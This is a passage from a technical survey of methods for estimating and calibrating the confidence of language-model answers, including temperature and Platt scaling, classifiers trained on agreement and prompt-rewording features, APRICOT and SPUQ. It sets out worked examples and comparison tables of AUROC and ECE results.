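An agreement of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.60 here only by coincidence. On a harder set of questions, the intercept w₀ might be −3 instead of −2, and the same agreement would then give a 35% chance that the answer is correct. Fitting one curve also roughly halves the margin of error at 0.6, provided the true relationship has roughly the same shape as the curve.

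### Why the fit approaches the true frequency

Logistic regression picks w₀ and w₁ to minimise the log loss, which is −ln p for each right answer and −ln(1 − p) for each wrong one. Take the 50 answers with agreement of 0.6, of which 26 are right. If a method gives them all the confidence c, their total loss is

−26 ln c − 24 ln(1 − c)

This is smallest when 26/c = 24/(1 − c), which gives c = 0.52, the share of answers that are right. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the true probability always gives the best expected score. The Brier score is also proper.

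A loss equal to the absolute difference between the confidence and the label does not have this property. For 26 correct and 24 incorrect answers that all get confidence c, the total loss would be 26(1 − c) + 24c = 26 − 2c. This is smallest at c = 1, so training would push the confidence to 1 even though only 52% of the answers are correct.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) give the general version of the argument in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*. Whatever features a classifier uses, the function with the lowest expected log loss is the probability that the answer is correct given those features. A fitted classifier only approximates this function. The curve in the example, which has two coefficients and was fitted to 300 answers, gives 0.60 where the labels give 0.52.

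Further features are useful because they can improve discrimination. Mbacke and colleagues are right that adding features can't worsen the calibration of this ideal function, but that is little reason to add them, because the constant forecast is calibrated too.

### Temperature scaling of stated confidence

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction for a stated confidence c, divides the log-odds of c by a single coefficient T and converts the result back into a probability. A stated 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. With T = 2 this becomes 1.47, or a probability of about 0.81. The same T turns 0.80 into 0.67 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. Values of T above 1 move confidence towards 0.5, and values below 1 move it away. T is applied after the model has replied and is separate from the sampling temperature, so a user can choose it regardless of which settings the provider allows them to change.

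To find the temperature T, the user tries many values on labelled answers and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error or log loss. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so no temperature changes it, and the user has to replace it with something like 99% first.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model is right 25% of the time and always states a confidence above 50%, it stays overconfident by at least 25 points. Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, fitting each correction on 200 labelled questions. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, the calibration error after correction was close to the minimum this constraint allows.

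Platt scaling removes the limit by adding an intercept. It is logistic regression with the log-odds of the stated confidence as its only feature. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge correctly, and its ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, where ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling and to 0.008 with Platt scaling. The intercept matters less when a model is better calibrated to begin with. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the same model had an ECE of 0.176 before scaling, and temperature scaling reduced it slightly more than Platt scaling did (to 0.021 versus 0.026).

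A third option, isotonic regression, assumes no particular curve and fits the best step function that never decreases. It often gives a low ECE, but it creates ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3.

In Shen's tests, neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling changed the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed the same. After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B's confidence scores were well calibrated, but their AUROC was still 0.516, so they were almost useless for picking out the right answers. Improving the ranking takes more information than a single stated confidence score.

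### Adding the model's record on similar questions

Mbacke and colleagues start from the observation that people rarely deploy a model without first testing it on labelled questions. Those labels show which kinds of question the model gets right, and scores computed from a single question ignore this. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the labelled questions into a training set and a reference set.
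2. Convert every question into a vector with an embedding model. For each training question, find the 20 reference questions whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own.
3. Record whether the model answered each of the 20 correctly and how similar each one is. Add the mean and standard deviation of both lists, which makes 44 features.
4. Add existing scores for the answer, such as the model's stated confidence, the semantic entropy and the degree and eigenvalue scores.
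5. Train a logistic regression and a random forest to predict the correctness label, and keep whichever has the higher AUROC.

In a simplified version with two features, the fitted log-odds that an answer is correct might be −3 + 3s + 2m, where s is the agreement and m is the share of the 20 similar questions that the model got right. With agreement of 0.6, the estimated probability that an answer is correct rises from 0.35 if the model got 6 of the 20 right to 0.65 if it got 18 right.

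A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees. One tree might first split the answers by whether agreement is above 0.7, then split each group by whether the model got at least 12 of the 20 similar questions right. The tree's estimate for a new answer is the share of right answers in the final group it falls into. Unlike logistic regression, a forest can learn that the model's record on similar questions matters a lot when agreement is low and hardly at all when agreement is high.

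Mbacke and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions on four datasets of 4,326 to 10,000 questions each. For each question, they had the model generate the answer to be judged by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 20 more responses at temperature 1. The table covers the two datasets with free-text answers, Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA, and leaves out the two that are multiple-choice. In the table, "agreement" means the best of the scores based on the 20 extra responses.

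| Model and dataset | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated | ECE, stated with temperature scaling | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, NQ | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |
| Mini, NQ | 0.703 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.330 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Mini, SimpleQA | 0.640 | 0.790 | 0.786 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.024 |
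| Nano, NQ | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.304 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Nano, SimpleQA | 0.644 | 0.725 | 0.755 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

On Natural Questions, the combination ranks answers better than either kind of score alone, by 0.04 to 0.06. On SimpleQA with GPT-4.1, most of the improvement over stated confidence comes from agreement. The combination improves on agreement alone by only 0.013, less than the typical variation between the five runs that the paper averages. The classifier does improve calibration there, lowering the ECE from 0.325 to 0.040.

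Temperature scaling reached only 0.183 in that case, perhaps because of the limit Shen describes. If GPT-4.1 gets fewer than half of SimpleQA's hard questions right and seldom states a confidence below 50%, no temperature can calibrate it. Mbacke and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, so it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement comes from the extra features and how much from the intercept.

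Elsewhere temperature scaling does very well. Across all four datasets and the three GPT-4.1 models, it had a lower ECE than the combined method in five of twelve cases and tied in one. Its ECE was lower by at most 0.013, while the combined method's was lower by as much as 0.143. But temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the answers as poor as before. With GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, it had a lower ECE than the combined method (0.016 against 0.029) but also a lower AUROC (0.715 against 0.774), so the combined method is more useful for choosing which answers to check.

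The combined method also outperformed the individual scores it combines with LLaMA 4 Maverick, an open model from another developer. Its AUROC was 0.796 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.762 for the best agreement score, and 0.787 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.778.

#### With only one response

To avoid generating twenty extra responses, Mbacke and colleagues also tried a version that uses one answer, the model's stated confidence in it and the record on similar questions. Its AUROC was on average about 0.015 higher than that of stated confidence alone, so the record helps modestly.

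How well the one-response version works depends on the dataset. With GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.735, better than the 0.709 for the best agreement score, which needs 20 extra responses. On SimpleQA its AUROC was only 0.667, far below the 0.769 for agreement. Its calibration also varied. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.088, about half that of temperature scaling, but temperature scaling alone was better calibrated in seven of the twelve cases. The largest gap among those seven was for the mini model on Natural Questions, where the ECE was 0.015 for temperature scaling and 0.062 for the one-response version.

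### APRICOT

A classifier can also work from the text alone. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduces APRICOT, which fine-tunes a small language model, DeBERTaV3, to predict confidence from the question and answer. Once trained, the classifier doesn't need repeated replies or a stated confidence.

Ulmer and colleagues group similar questions and train the small model to predict the share of each group that the language model answered correctly, instead of a 1 or 0 for each answer. If a group has five questions about Olympic host cities and the language model got four right, all five answers have a target of 0.8, including the wrong one. The small model therefore learns mostly how hard a topic is. It did reasonably well even when given only the question.

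They trained it on about 12,000 questions from TriviaQA and a similar number from CoQA. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5, which was right 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 55% on CoQA. The last column gives the Brier score from always forecasting GPT-3.5's accuracy on that dataset.

| Dataset | AUROC, stated percentage | AUROC, APRICOT | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, APRICOT | Brier score, APRICOT | Brier score, constant forecast |
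|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CoQA | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

On CoQA the improvement is large. On TriviaQA, APRICOT ranks answers better than GPT-3.5's own percentages but hardly improves on the constant forecast.

When Mbacke and colleagues ran APRICOT on the GPT-4.1 family, it did no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.54. Its ECE on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was above 0.9 for all three models, which is possible only if confidence and accuracy are near opposite ends of the scale. Always predicting the average accuracy in the training data would have given a far lower ECE, so the training probably failed. Mbacke and colleagues used the default settings from the published code and acknowledge that tuning would probably help. Their result is a good reason to check APRICOT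 on held-out labels before using it, but it is weak evidence against the idea behind the method. They also added question embeddings to their own features and found no consistent benefit.

### Other ways to combine the replies

An average agreement score doesn't show which replies agree. *Assessing Confidence in Large Language Models by Classifying Task Correctness* (ICLR 2025 workshop) proposes using the answer's similarity to each of the other replies as a separate feature and training a classifier on a small labelled dataset. Across six datasets of questions and summaries, its estimates were generally better calibrated and more predictive than those of the closest alternatives.

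Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, describe a full version. They sampled five replies at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, so that each answer had 29 similarities, measured by word overlap. They trained a random forest on half of 1,000 questions per dataset and tested it on the other half. With Llama 3.3 70B on CoQA, the average similarity had an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.272. The forest had 0.91 and 0.041. (The calibration error here uses bins with equal numbers of answers.)

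The labels behind these figures are doubtful. Bhattacharjya and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5, which made Llama correct on only 37% of the questions even when the forest chose the best reply. Lin and colleagues, who used a judge model, had found about 80% of the older GPT-3.5's CoQA answers correct. The ROUGE rule probably counted many good long answers as wrong, and the forest, whose features also measure word overlap, may have partly learned to detect length.

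The same paper also tests a method without learned weights, which treats each similarity as independent evidence and multiplies the evidence together. In a test on writing database queries with Code Llama 34B, this method ranked answers about as well as the forest (0.68 and 0.69), but its calibration error was 0.298, compared with 0.036 for the forest. Replies from one model tend to share mistakes, so treating them as independent can make the estimate far too extreme.

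Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, combine any set of confidence scores more simply, with a weighted average. The weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, and a program searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC on graded answers. For example, if agreement is 0.8 with weight 0.5, a semantic-entropy score is 0.6 with weight 0.3, and the model's own verdict is 1 with weight 0.2, the combined score is 0.78.

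They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, with 15 extra replies per question from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. For Gemini, the average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six. The Gemini average included token probabilities, which were unavailable for GPT-3.5, but the findings for GPT-3.5 were similar.

The 0.78 is not a probability, because searching for the highest AUROC does not calibrate the scores. The user still has to fit a curve that converts them into probabilities.

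Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and found that most of the individual scores did better. Logistic regression can rank answers by any weighted sum of the scores, including the one their search found, so the problem must lie in how the weights were fitted. In Mbacke and colleagues' tests of the GPT-4.1 family, logistic regression beat every individual score in eleven of twelve cases, with thousands of labelled questions and the record on similar questions as extra features. Both logistic regression and a search for weights are worth trying on the same labels.

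### What the labels cost

Calibration methods with more parameters need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured this for a model that picks options and assigns scores. Temperature scaling's average ECE fell from 0.089 with ten labels per decision type to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling's average ECE became lower than temperature scaling's at 40 labels per type and reached 0.046 at 320.

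Calibrating an accurate model takes more labels, because its errors are rare. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that 50 labelled answers cut calibration error substantially on mathematics questions, but that easier datasets took more labels to give stable results. If a model is right 95% of the time, 50 random answers contain only two or three mistakes. Ma and colleagues suggest including more mistakes in the labelled set. A user who does this has to weight the answers back to their true proportions when fitting the curve, or every confidence will come out too low.

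A few hundred labels are thus enough to fit a curve with one or two coefficients. They may not be enough for Mbacke and colleagues' method, which needs similar questions in the reference set. Mbacke and colleagues tested it with thousands of questions per dataset. In either case, the user should set aside more labels for testing.

The labelled answers also have to come from the same model, kind of question and sampling procedure as the answers the calibration will be applied to. Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic curve to token probabilities from Qwen3 4B on grade-school mathematics and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset. Llama's ECE rose from 0.166 to about 0.62. In Shen's tests, using a separate temperature for each combination of model and task, instead of one for all of them, lowered the average ECE from 0.157 to 0.072. An old curve can therefore become wrong when the provider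 updates the model or the questions change.

The classifier inherits any errors in its labels, such as a ROUGE rule's bias against long answers, and testing it on labels from the same rule will not reveal them. This applies equally to Mbacke and colleagues' approach and to Pedapati and colleagues' classifier, which uses features obtained by rewording the prompt.

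## Rewording the prompt and learning from how the answers change

Rewording a prompt can expose a mistake that the model makes every time the original prompt is repeated. If the new wording produces a different answer, that suggests the original answer is unreliable. Pedapati and colleagues alter the prompt in several ways, measure how much the answers vary, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that the original answer is correct from these measurements.

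### Six strategies

The paper's example is the SQuAD passage on the Normans, with the question "In what country is Normandy located?" The passage calls Normandy "a region of France", but it also mentions raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway, which are all plausible wrong answers.

| Strategy | What the program does | Reply in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic decoding | Keeps the prompt and varies how the model picks tokens | France, Denmark, Iceland, Norway (four replies) |
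| Paraphrase | Translates the passage into French and back | Iceland |
| Sentence reordering | Moves the last sentence of the passage to second place | Denmark |
| Entity repetition | Repeats a sentence that contains names | France |
| Stopword removal | Deletes common words such as "the", "are" and "to" | Norway |
| Split-response check | Compares two parts of one reply | "Normandy is located in Denmark. Normandy is located in Iceland." |

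Stochastic decoding is close to asking the same question several times. The program collects one reply by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and one by beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and returns the most likely one. It collects three more by nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely ones.

Pedapati and colleagues use two translation models to produce the paraphrase. In the example, the translated passage says that Normandy "came to bear because of Normans", which is clumsy but keeps the fact needed to answer the question. They first had a language model write the paraphrase, but it left out parts of long passages.

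Pedapati and colleagues noticed that a model's output could change when names came in a different order, even though the meaning stayed the same. Reordering and repetition both start with a program that finds names of people, places and organisations. To reorder, the program shuffles some of the sentences that contain them. To repeat, it picks one such sentence and writes it three times.

The split-response check randomly cuts a reply into two parts of at least one sentence each, without sending a new prompt. An NLI model then estimates the probability that one part contradicts the other. The check repeats this with several cuts and keeps the highest probability.

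The strategies alter the passage if the prompt has one, and otherwise the question. This weakens some of them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which have no passage. Most of their questions are a single sentence, so reordering sentences gives the model essentially the same question again. Stopword removal, by contrast, can change what a question asks, because the list that Pedapati and colleagues use, from the NLTK software library, includes "who", "when", "where" and "not". Even a model that knows the answer might then reply differently.

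### Eleven features and their cost

The program collects five replies for each of the first five strategies, 25 in all. It counts the semantic sets in each group of five and averages the ROUGE scores between pairs of replies in that group, which gives ten features. The contradiction probability from the split-response check is the eleventh.

Suppose that the five replies to the reordered passage are France three times and Denmark twice. They form two semantic sets. Four of the ten possible pairs match, three among the France replies and one between the Denmark replies, so the average ROUGE score is 0.4. Logistic regression then combines the features. With only these two, the fitted log-odds might be

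−1 + 4 × (average ROUGE) − 0.5 × (number of sets)

The three-to-two split gives a score of −1 + 1.6 − 1 = −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40. Five identical replies would give a probability of 0.92, and five different ones would give 0.03. The full model has a coefficient for each of the eleven features.

Ten of the eleven features measure uncertainty about the question, so a user who got the answer Denmark would see the same 0.40 as a user who got France. The eleventh depends on the reply, but it needs at least two sentences, and the prompts ask for answers of a few words. The lack of a separate score for each answer matters little when the user keeps the greedy reply, which is usually the most common one, but it matters more when the provider fixes the settings and the user has to judge whatever reply arrives.

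The method takes 250,000 requests for 10,000 new questions, plus 25,000 for a training set of 1,000 labelled questions. On SQuAD and CoQA, each request includes the whole passage.

### Results on four question-answering datasets

Pedapati and colleagues used the validation questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, CoQA and Natural Questions, between 7,830 and 10,600 per dataset. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and dataset on 1,000 labelled questions, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five runs. They assigned the labels using the ROUGE rule with a threshold of 0.3. The first version of the paper covered Llama 2 13B, Flan-UL2 and Mistral 7B, and the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 also covered GPT-4.

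They compared the classifier with seven scores that use no labels: the number of semantic sets, the average ROUGE score between replies, semantic entropy, the degree, eigenvalue and eccentricity scores, and the average of five stated confidences. The table gives the best of the seven in each column.

| Dataset and model | AUROC, best of seven | AUROC, classifier | ECE, best of seven | ECE, classifier |
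|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| CoQA, Llama | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CoQA, Mistral | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| CoQA, GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
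| Natural Questions, GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The classifier had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE in all 16 combinations. Its average lead in AUROC over the best of the seven other methods was 0.08 for the three smaller models but only 0.035 for GPT-4. With GPT-4, the next-best method on every dataset was averaging five stated confidences, which takes a fifth as many requests as the classifier.

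The paper's discussion gives slightly larger leads than its results table, such as 11 points instead of 9 for Llama on TriviaQA. The larger figures match a comparison without stated confidence, a method the first version of the paper didn't include.

The classifier would be expected to have a lower ECE because it learned its probabilities from 1,000 labels of the same kind as those in the test. Fitting a curve to the eigenvalue score with the same labels would probably have closed much of the ECE gap but none of the AUROC gap, so the AUROCs are more informative.

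### Fewer replies, fewer labels and equal numbers of requests

Using three replies per strategy instead of five cuts the requests per question from 25 to 15. This lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03, and the classifier still beat the best of the seven scores in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was GPT-4 on TriviaQA, where the classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 and the averaged stated confidence had 0.94.

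Cutting the training set to 250 labels hurt performance more in some cases. For Flan-UL2 on Natural Questions, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.86, no better than the best score that uses no labels. The classifier trained on 250 labels beat the best such score in 13 of the 16 combinations, tied in two and did worse in one. Its ECE never exceeded 0.07.

The classifier had 25 replies to work with and its rivals had five, which might have explained its lead, so Pedapati and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of requests for every method. The results barely changed. The classifier's own figures are the same as before, so they presumably gave the other methods more replies. If so, the number of replies doesn't explain the lead.

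However, that result is surprisingly stable. In 14 of the 16 combinations, each of the seven rival methods has the same AUROC, to two decimal places, in both comparisons. Lin and colleagues found that more replies usually improve scores of this kind, and even if they didn't here, a new set of replies would normally shift some of the figures by 0.01. The control is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems until somebody repeats it.

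### Which features mattered

Pedapati and colleagues rank the features by the size of their coefficients. The same features tend to come first for every model on a given dataset:

- On TriviaQA and CoQA, the top feature for all four models is the average ROUGE score between replies to the unaltered prompt.
- On SQuAD, it is the average ROUGE score between replies to the reordered passage, again for all four models.
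- On Natural Questions, it is the average ROUGE score between replies to the paraphrased question, except for Flan-UL2, where the number of semantic sets after stopword removal comes first.

Entity repetition ranks second or third on SQuAD and CoQA for most models. The split-response check never makes the top four.

Coefficients are only a rough guide to a feature's importance. A ROUGE score runs from 0 to 1 and a count of semantic sets from 1 to 5, so unless the features are first put on a common scale, the same coefficient gives the count a larger effect on the prediction. When two features rise and fall together, as these probably do, the fit can also shift weight from one to the other without changing the predictions much. For instance, sentence reordering is among the top features on Natural Questions, even though there is almost nothing to reorder in that dataset. It probably serves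 as a second sample of replies to the same question.

Adding up to 256 tokens of the prompt's text to the features helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the results worse. Pedapati and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the classifier then had hundreds of inputs and only 1,000 labels. Ulmer and colleagues had about twelve times as many labels per dataset for APRICOT, which also learns from text.

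### Using one model's classifier on another

Because the models share important features, Pedapati and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one model's answers works on another's. The table gives the AUROCs on CoQA, where they dropped the most.

| Classifier trained on | Llama's answers | Flan-UL2's answers | Mistral's answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
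| Flan-UL2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Comparing a borrowed classifier with the target model's own, down a column, shows how much performance is lost by borrowing. On GPT-4's answers, Mistral's classifier scores 0.93 and GPT-4's own scores 0.95. Pedapati and colleagues point out that Mistral's classifier does better on the other models than on Mistral itself, but that comparison runs along a row and mostly shows that Mistral's errors are harder to predict.

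The four datasets give 48 such transfers, with an average loss of about 0.02. The largest loss, from 0.87 to 0.79, came from applying Llama's classifier to Flan-UL2's answers on CoQA. The degree score does at least as well there without labels. On SQuAD, Mistral's classifier ranked Flan-UL2's answers better than Flan-UL2's own classifier did (0.83 against 0.80).

Reusing a classifier on a new model could save a user from labelling answers again whenever a provider replaces its model, but only for ranking answers. Pedapati and colleagues measured the transfers by AUROC and AUARC, neither of which tests calibration, and Ma and colleagues' calibration curve failed badly when they moved it from one model to another. A user who reuses a classifier should at least refit its intercept on a small set of new labels.

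Each transfer is also within a single dataset. Pedapati and colleagues expect transfers between datasets to be harder, partly because some datasets include passages and others don't.

### An AUARC that does not fit

On SQuAD with Llama, Pedapati and colleagues report an AUARC of 0.68 for the classifier and between 0.28 and 0.37 for the seven other scores. The classifier's lead of 0.31 over the best of these is far larger than its leads in the rest of their results. In 13 of the 16 combinations, its AUARC is within 0.05 of that of the best other score.

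If all methods rank the same answers with the same labels, they share the same accuracy a and therefore the same AUARC ceiling, a(1 − ln a). Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) derived an equivalent formula for image classifiers in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, using the error rate of the accepted predictions instead of their accuracy. Readers can use the ceiling to check whether the published figures are compatible, which Pedapati and colleagues do not do.

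An AUARC of 0.68 is possible only if the accuracy a is at least 0.32, and rejecting answers at random would then give an expected AUARC of at least 0.32. Eccentricity (0.28), the number of semantic sets (0.30) and stated confidence (0.31) all fall below that, so they look worse than random, but their AUROCs of 0.58, 0.65 and 0.61 are better than random.

This is strange but not quite impossible, because AUARC gives more weight than AUROC to the most confident answers. Using the two measures together gives a stricter test. Let s be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most confident to 1 for the least. With n answers, the AUARC is close to

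(1/n) Σ −ln s, summed over the correct answers

For a given accuracy, the AUROC depends only on the average position of the correct answers. Because the curve −ln s falls steeply at first and then flattens, the AUARC for a given AUROC is highest when the correct answers are split between the very top and the very bottom of the ranking, and lowest when they form one unbroken block.

These two extremes limit the accuracy that is consistent with each pair of published figures. The classifier's AUROC of 0.83 and AUARC of 0.68 are possible only if accuracy is at least 37%, and the eigenvalue score's AUROC of 0.74 and AUARC of 0.37 only if it is at most 34%. No single accuracy fits both methods, even after allowing for rounding.

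The transfer results also support this. When classifiers trained on other models ranked the same Llama answers, the AUARC was 0.65 with GPT-4's classifier, 0.89 with Flan-UL2's and 0.90 with Mistral's, although the AUROCs were all between 0.79 and 0.82. An AUARC of 0.90 would require an accuracy of at least 59%. The classifier's AUARC for Mistral on CoQA also differs between versions of the paper, from 0.49 in the first to 0.61 in a later one, with an AUROC of 0.81 in both.

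The figures may come from different sets of answers or different labels, or someone may have copied a number incorrectly, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine the cause. In any case, the lead of 0.31 is not evidence that the classifier works. The AUROCs for Llama on SQuAD, 0.83 against 0.74, are plausible on their own, but if the methods' AUARCs were computed with different labels, their AUROCs may have been too.

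### SPUQ

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also rewords the prompt, but uses a fixed formula instead of a trained classifier. In its example, GPT-3 answers the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" with "No", at a probability of 92%. This is wrong, since Jay-Z is older, and repeating the question would mostly produce the same "No". Given four paraphrases of the question, GPT-3 answers "Yes" to two and "No" to the other two.

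The confidence in the original answer y₀ to the prompt x₀ is its average similarity to the replies y₁ to y_k, with more weight for rewordings that stay close to the original prompt:

C = Σ s(y₀, yᵢ) s(x₀, xᵢ) / Σ s(x₀, xᵢ)

Here s is a similarity between two texts, such as ROUGE-L. With equal weights, the confidence in "No" is 2/4 = 0.50. If the two paraphrases that got "No" have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the original question, and the two that got "Yes" have 0.6 and 0.5, the confidence in "No" is 1.6/2.7 = 0.59. The weights limit the harm from a bad paraphrase, which Pedapati and colleagues' features do not. The formula also compares each reply with the answer the user has, so "Yes" would get a different confidence from "No".

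Gao and colleagues tried three ways of changing the prompt. The first is paraphrasing, with a single request to ChatGPT returning all the rewordings. The second adds characters that carry almost no meaning, such as line breaks or extra question marks. The third replaces the system message, the general instruction that comes before the user's question, with a variant such as "You are a friendly assistant". Paraphrasing gave the lowest ECE in more than half of the tests. Also raising the temperature lowered the ECE further. Using more than about five altered prompts improved the results little.

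The SPUQ paper tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2 on CoQA, TruthfulQA and two sets of yes-or-no questions. SPUQ's ECE was on average 50% lower than that of the comparison methods, which included asking the model to state its confidence and repeating the question without rewording it.

SPUQ trains no classifier, but it uses a few labels to choose its settings. For each model and dataset, Gao and colleagues chose the type of rewording, the temperature and the similarity measure that gave the lowest ECE on 30 labelled questions. With GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, five sets of 30 questions led to three different choices of settings, but the ECE on the test questions stayed between 0.082 and 0.103.

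Some of the fall in ECE may have little to do with detecting errors. A higher temperature makes replies less alike and so lowers every confidence, which improves the calibration of an overconfident method even if the ranking stays the same. Gao and colleagues did not report AUROC, but they found that SPUQ's confidence usually had the highest correlation with accuracy, so SPUQ probably improved the ranking as well.

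Wang and Zhang measured the ranking directly, with newer models and judge labels. They used the original and four rewritten versions of each question from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA. The table gives AUROCs averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Degree score, same prompt repeated | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.762 | 0.782 |

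SPUQ does slightly better on TriviaQA and clearly worse on CoQA. It may do worse on CoQA because a paraphrase can easily change what a question in a conversation refers to. On average, SPUQ scores just behind SelfCheckGPT (0.783) and ahead of semantic entropy (0.761).

These methods measure similarity differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. Wang and Zhang's version of SPUQ compares sentence vectors, while the degree score uses an NLI model. A fairer comparison for SPUQ is a method that averages the similarity of sentence vectors over repeated replies to the same prompt. That method had an AUROC of 0.765, so rewording seems to add about 0.01.

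Wang and Zhang also tested Inverse-Entropy, which checks whether similar rewordings receive similar replies. It had a lower AUROC than SPUQ (0.756) but the lowest average ECE of the eleven methods that compare several replies (0.120, against 0.145 for SPUQ). They warn that ECEs are hard to compare across these methods because most of the scores must first be converted into probabilities.

### Rewording or training?

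Pedapati and colleagues' classifier uses reworded prompts and 1,000 labels, and the seven scores they compared it with use neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Separating their effects would require training one classifier on replies to the original prompt alone and another on replies to all the prompts, with the same labels and the same number of replies. They do not report this test, but some of their results suggest how it might turn out.

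Rewording seems to explain most of the lead on SQuAD. For Flan-UL2, the only feature with a coefficient above 0.0001 is the average ROUGE score between replies to the reordered passage. A classifier with one feature ranks answers in the same order as the feature itself, so the labels can only have helped to select it. This feature has an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the same measure without reordering. Reordering a long passage apparently reveals when a model picks the wrong name from it.

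On TriviaQA, training probably matters more. With GPT-4, the two most important features are the average ROUGE score and the number of semantic sets for the unaltered prompt. Both are among the seven scores that the classifier beat, and the classifier can use the labels to weight them and add other features.

Other studies show that training can help without rewording. Bhattacharjya and colleagues' random forest used only replies to the original prompt. Li et al. (2025), in *Graph-Based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, build a graph that links replies that agree. They then train a neural network on it to estimate the probability that each reply is correct. They report good calibration, including on kinds of question not in the training data.

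Part of the gain from training may also come from predicting the ROUGE rule's mistakes on long answers, which the seven untrained scores could not be fitted to do.

Rewording the prompt varies the replies without control over the temperature, which gives users of models with fixed sampling settings an extra reason to try it. They can replace the stochastic-decoding replies with ordinary repeated ones. A user who has labelled questions can collect ten replies to the original prompt and ten to reworded versions, train one classifier on each group, and compare the classifiers on held-out labels. If the two rank answers about equally well, repeating the original prompt is the better choice because it is simpler and avoids the risk of changing the question.

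## Evidence on question answering

In their June 2026 benchmark, Wang and Zhang ran 24 confidence estimation methods on the same four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini). This allows a fairer comparison than most papers, which introduce one method and compare it with a few rivals on their own choice of models and datasets. Wang and Zhang used 500 test questions from each dataset and another 50 for tuning. Methods that compare replies used five per question, sampled at a temperature of 1.

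Three of the datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA) require free-text answers. GPT-5.1 compared these with the reference answers and marked them correct or incorrect. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of these three datasets with the four models. "Repeated" means that the model answered and stated its confidence five times.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, once | 0.698 | 0.254 |
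| Single number, once | 0.722 | 0.235 |
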